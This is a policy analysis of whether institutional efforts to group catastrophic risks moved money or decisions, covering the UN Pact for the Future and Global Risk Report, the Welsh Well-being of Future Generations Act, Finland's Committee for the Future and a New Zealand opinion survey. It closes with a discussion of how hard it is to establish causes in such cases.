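In his report *Our Common Agenda*, published in September 2021 during the Covid-19 pandemic, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed several ways to deal with global risks together, including an emergency platform, a declaration on future generations and a regular report on global risks. Governments negotiated over these and many other ideas for three years, then adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024.

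The emergency platform came closest to an all-hazards approach. It would have been a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others after any sufficiently large shock, whether a pandemic, a climate disaster or a failure of the internet. Although Guterres did not propose a new permanent body, some governments worried that the platform would give the Secretary-General too much discretion or duplicate the work of existing organisations.

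The final pact did not create the platform. In Action 54, governments asked the Secretary-General to consider how to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within its existing authority. Guterres later committed to finalising standard operating procedures for responding to these shocks by December 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. Such procedures can save time in a crisis because officials know in advance whom to call, but they do not give anyone the authority to move money from one risk to another.

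Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the pact. The declaration is not legally binding, and they agreed to review it in 2028. In it, they took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations but did not require one. In 2026 a UN University research centre was still campaigning for a UN commissioner for future generations, according to the Global Challenges Foundation.

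Another annex to the pact, the Global Digital Compact, had more tangible results. In it, governments committed to creating the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A negotiation about many risks therefore helped to produce new institutions for one of them. This is a benefit of bundling, but not the one that advocates of an all-hazards approach usually promise.

### Has the UN's risk report changed any decision?

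The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* also began as a proposal in *Our Common Agenda*, where Guterres suggested publishing one every five years. The UN has published them more often than that, releasing the first in mid-2025 and the second in September 2026.

The decision that the first report most plausibly influenced was to create a task team on misinformation. Respondents had named misinformation as one of the risks for which international institutions were least prepared, and Guterres promised to create the team immediately. But Dawn (2025) reported that the UN's communications department had already begun to assess how misinformation affected the organisation's work. The UN had also published principles on the subject in 2024. In Kingdon's terms, the survey probably gave officials another argument for a solution they already favoured.

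There is no clear example of the UN or a government moving money because of the report. In the second survey, 86% of respondents said there was not enough funding for reducing risks, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). It is too early to expect much of a response, because the report came out only in September.

Governments that used the report to set budgets might get poor results, because it measures how people perceive risks. Environmental risks have slipped down the list because they are less visible, the report warns, which does not make them less dangerous. Pandemics dropped out of the top ten in every region between the two surveys, so a government that followed the rankings would have cut disease surveillance only six years after Covid-19 began.

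The survey's map of connections between risks may be more useful. It shows 705 connections, the strongest between geopolitical tension and large-scale war. But like Britain's chronic risks analysis, the map gives officials no basis for dividing money between risks.

### Wales

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 groups policies by how long their effects last. Public bodies such as councils, health boards and the Welsh Government must work towards seven goals, including health, equality and a resilient environment, without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. An independent commissioner advises and monitors them on a budget of roughly £1.6 million a year. A public body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations must explain why, but the commissioner cannot veto its decisions.

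In the best-known decision linked to the act, First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected a relief road for the M4 near Newport in June 2019. The Welsh Government had long planned the road, at a cost of well over £1 billion. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued that the plan was inconsistent with the act, but a planning inspector had recommended building the road after a long public inquiry.

Drakeford said he rejected the road because the government was not willing to commit the money and because he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. He would have rejected it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. The act probably made the environmental reason easier to defend. But the government might have approved a cheaper road despite the same objections, and a first minister who cared about the environment could have rejected the road without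 the act.

Evaluations of the act as a whole are less encouraging. A committee of the Welsh parliament reported in 2021 that late and short-term funding from the Welsh Government made it hard for public bodies to plan ahead. Wales's Auditor General concluded in 2025 that the act was influencing public bodies but not producing the system-wide change that legislators intended. The act is also hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it against a school closure in 2019, a High Court judge refused to let the argument proceed because the act's duties were too general and aspirational to give individuals a legal claim.

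Wales is also a limited test for catastrophic risks because, in practice, the Welsh act covers much of climate policy but very little AI policy. The British government controls defence and most of the powers needed to regulate AI companies, so the act could not determine how much priority either received. It can affect transport, health, planning and land use, which matter a great deal for emissions and flooding.

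### Finland

Finland's parliament set up a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members study long-term trends and new technologies, and prepare parliament's response to a report on the future that each government submits once per term. Recchia and Belfield describe the committee as a think tank that also advises on legislation with long-range effects. It rarely handles bills itself and has no budget to divide between risks.

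This makes the committee's influence hard to detect. It may change how its members think, and some of them later become ministers. But a 2022 review of Finland's government by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found a gap between the country's extensive work on the future and the decisions its officials made. The review covered the whole system of government, so this finding is only partly about the committee.

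Finland is unusually well prepared for emergencies, but its civil defence shelters and emergency stockpiles are much older than the committee and owe more to the country's wars with the Soviet Union and its long border with Russia. The shelters have room for about 4.8 million people, most of the population, and Finland opened its stockpiles of medical equipment at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A separate agency manages the stockpiles, and a levy on energy pays for them.

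The stockpiles are arguably the better example of an all-hazards approach, because they have a clear owner, regular funding and a purpose that does not depend on which disaster happens. However, they do little to prevent a disaster.

### Public support in New Zealand

Most New Zealanders surveyed in 2024 supported this kind of planning. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a survey of 1,012 adults, weighted to match the population, in which 66% supported specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on the risks. Between 8% and 15% opposed these measures, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

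Support differed little between left and right. This is encouraging for advocates who fear that grouping risks would make those risks partisan issues, though New Zealand's politics are less polarised than America's. Trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support, so Kerr and colleagues suggest that community leaders and politicians from different parties may be better at persuading people who distrust scientists.

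New Zealand's government has so far planned mainly for earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and severe space weather. The country grows more than enough food for its people, but its farms depend on imported fuel. A distant nuclear war, a pandemic or a cyberattack on shipping could each interrupt those imports, so a secure fuel supply would help with all three.

As in the American survey on disaster prevention, respondents did not have to pay for what they supported. Kerr and colleagues list competing priorities as one possible reason some people were neutral or opposed. They also favour a dedicated agency, which may have influenced their conclusions, although their sample was reasonably large.

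Government action can evidently fall far short of public support. New Zealand's Commission for the Future published a report on nuclear disaster in 1982, and the government abolished the commission the same year.

### Which cases moved resources?

| Case | What was grouped | Who owned it | Money, staff or law that moved | What stayed separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Six catastrophic hazards | Homeland Security and FEMA | A law requiring reports and plans, and one commissioned study | Budgets, regulation and most emergency plans |
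| United Nations | Global shocks, future generations and 28 surveyed risks | The Secretary-General | A declaration, new procedures and a regular report | Climate talks, AI governance and agency budgets |
| Wales | Long-term effects of public policy | Each public body, with a commissioner to advise | Binding duties, a small office and possibly the cancelled road | Defence and most AI regulation |
| Finland | Long-term trends and technologies | A parliamentary committee | A permanent committee | Bills, budgets and emergency stockpiles |

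In the United States and at the UN, grouping catastrophic risks together has mostly changed labels and processes. Even the process seems to have stalled in the United States after the first assessment. The UN's new AI institutions are a partial exception, but they deal with only one risk.

Wales is the most plausible case of a government changing how it used a large sum of money. Its act applies when public bodies make ordinary decisions, such as whether to build a road, whereas officials are free to ignore the American assessment and the UN survey. But the Welsh act did not require ministers to compare catastrophic risks. It influenced a decision about one road by giving more weight to the future, and a duty that covered only roads could have had the same effect.

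None of the four arrangements led the same officials to divide a budget between climate change and AI. They are therefore weak evidence about what dividing a budget this way would achieve, and their failures do not show that it would be useless.

### Why the causes are hard to establish

Judging what the Welsh act achieved requires knowing what Wales would have done without it. England, which has no future generations act, offers a partial comparison. In July 2024, mainly to save money, the British government cancelled a road tunnel near Stonehenge that would also have cost well over £1 billion. Since governments can cancel expensive and controversial roads without such an act, one cancelled road in Wales is not strong evidence that the act made the difference.

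Governments that create these offices may also have already cared more about the future. The Welsh Government had a legal duty to promote sustainable development from the start of devolution in 1999, long before the 2015 act. Anyone comparing Wales with a country that never showed such an interest would credit the act with effects that came from the older commitment.

Comparing how much each group changed over time helps with this problem. Suppose Welsh councils spent 10% of their budgets on prevention before the act and 14% afterwards, while similar English councils went from 10% to 13%. The Welsh share rose by four percentage points, but the English share rose by three, so at most one point can be attributed to the act. That is a fair estimate only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the act. Differences in funding or in the effects of Covid-19 could easily account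 for a single point.

Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, with the right to demand information and comment on bills. Parliament did not appoint a successor, partly because some members thought the office interfered too much. If influential offices are more likely to make enemies and disappear, those that remain will tend to be harmless, and a study of current offices would underestimate what such offices can do.

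Failures are also hard to explain. The American act may have achieved little because it provided no money and set no deadline for the annex, or because President Trump tried to dissolve FEMA, the agency responsible, soon after the assessment appeared. His opposition to the agency might have stalled even a better-designed law, and this one might have worked under a president who supported FEMA.

Researchers can be more confident about short chains of cause and effect. RAND's assessment cites the act as the reason it was written, so the law clearly led to the study. To show that the study changed a budget, researchers would need budget drafts from before and after it appeared, or interviews with the officials who wrote them.

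Wales may allow a better test. In 2024 the government extended the act to eight more public bodies, bringing the total to 56. Researchers could compare how those eight changed their spending with how the bodies already covered changed theirs over the same period. The sample would be small, and some of the new bodies may have adjusted early because they had known about the act for years. But unlike any of the existing evidence, the comparison would hold the country, the government and the timing constant.
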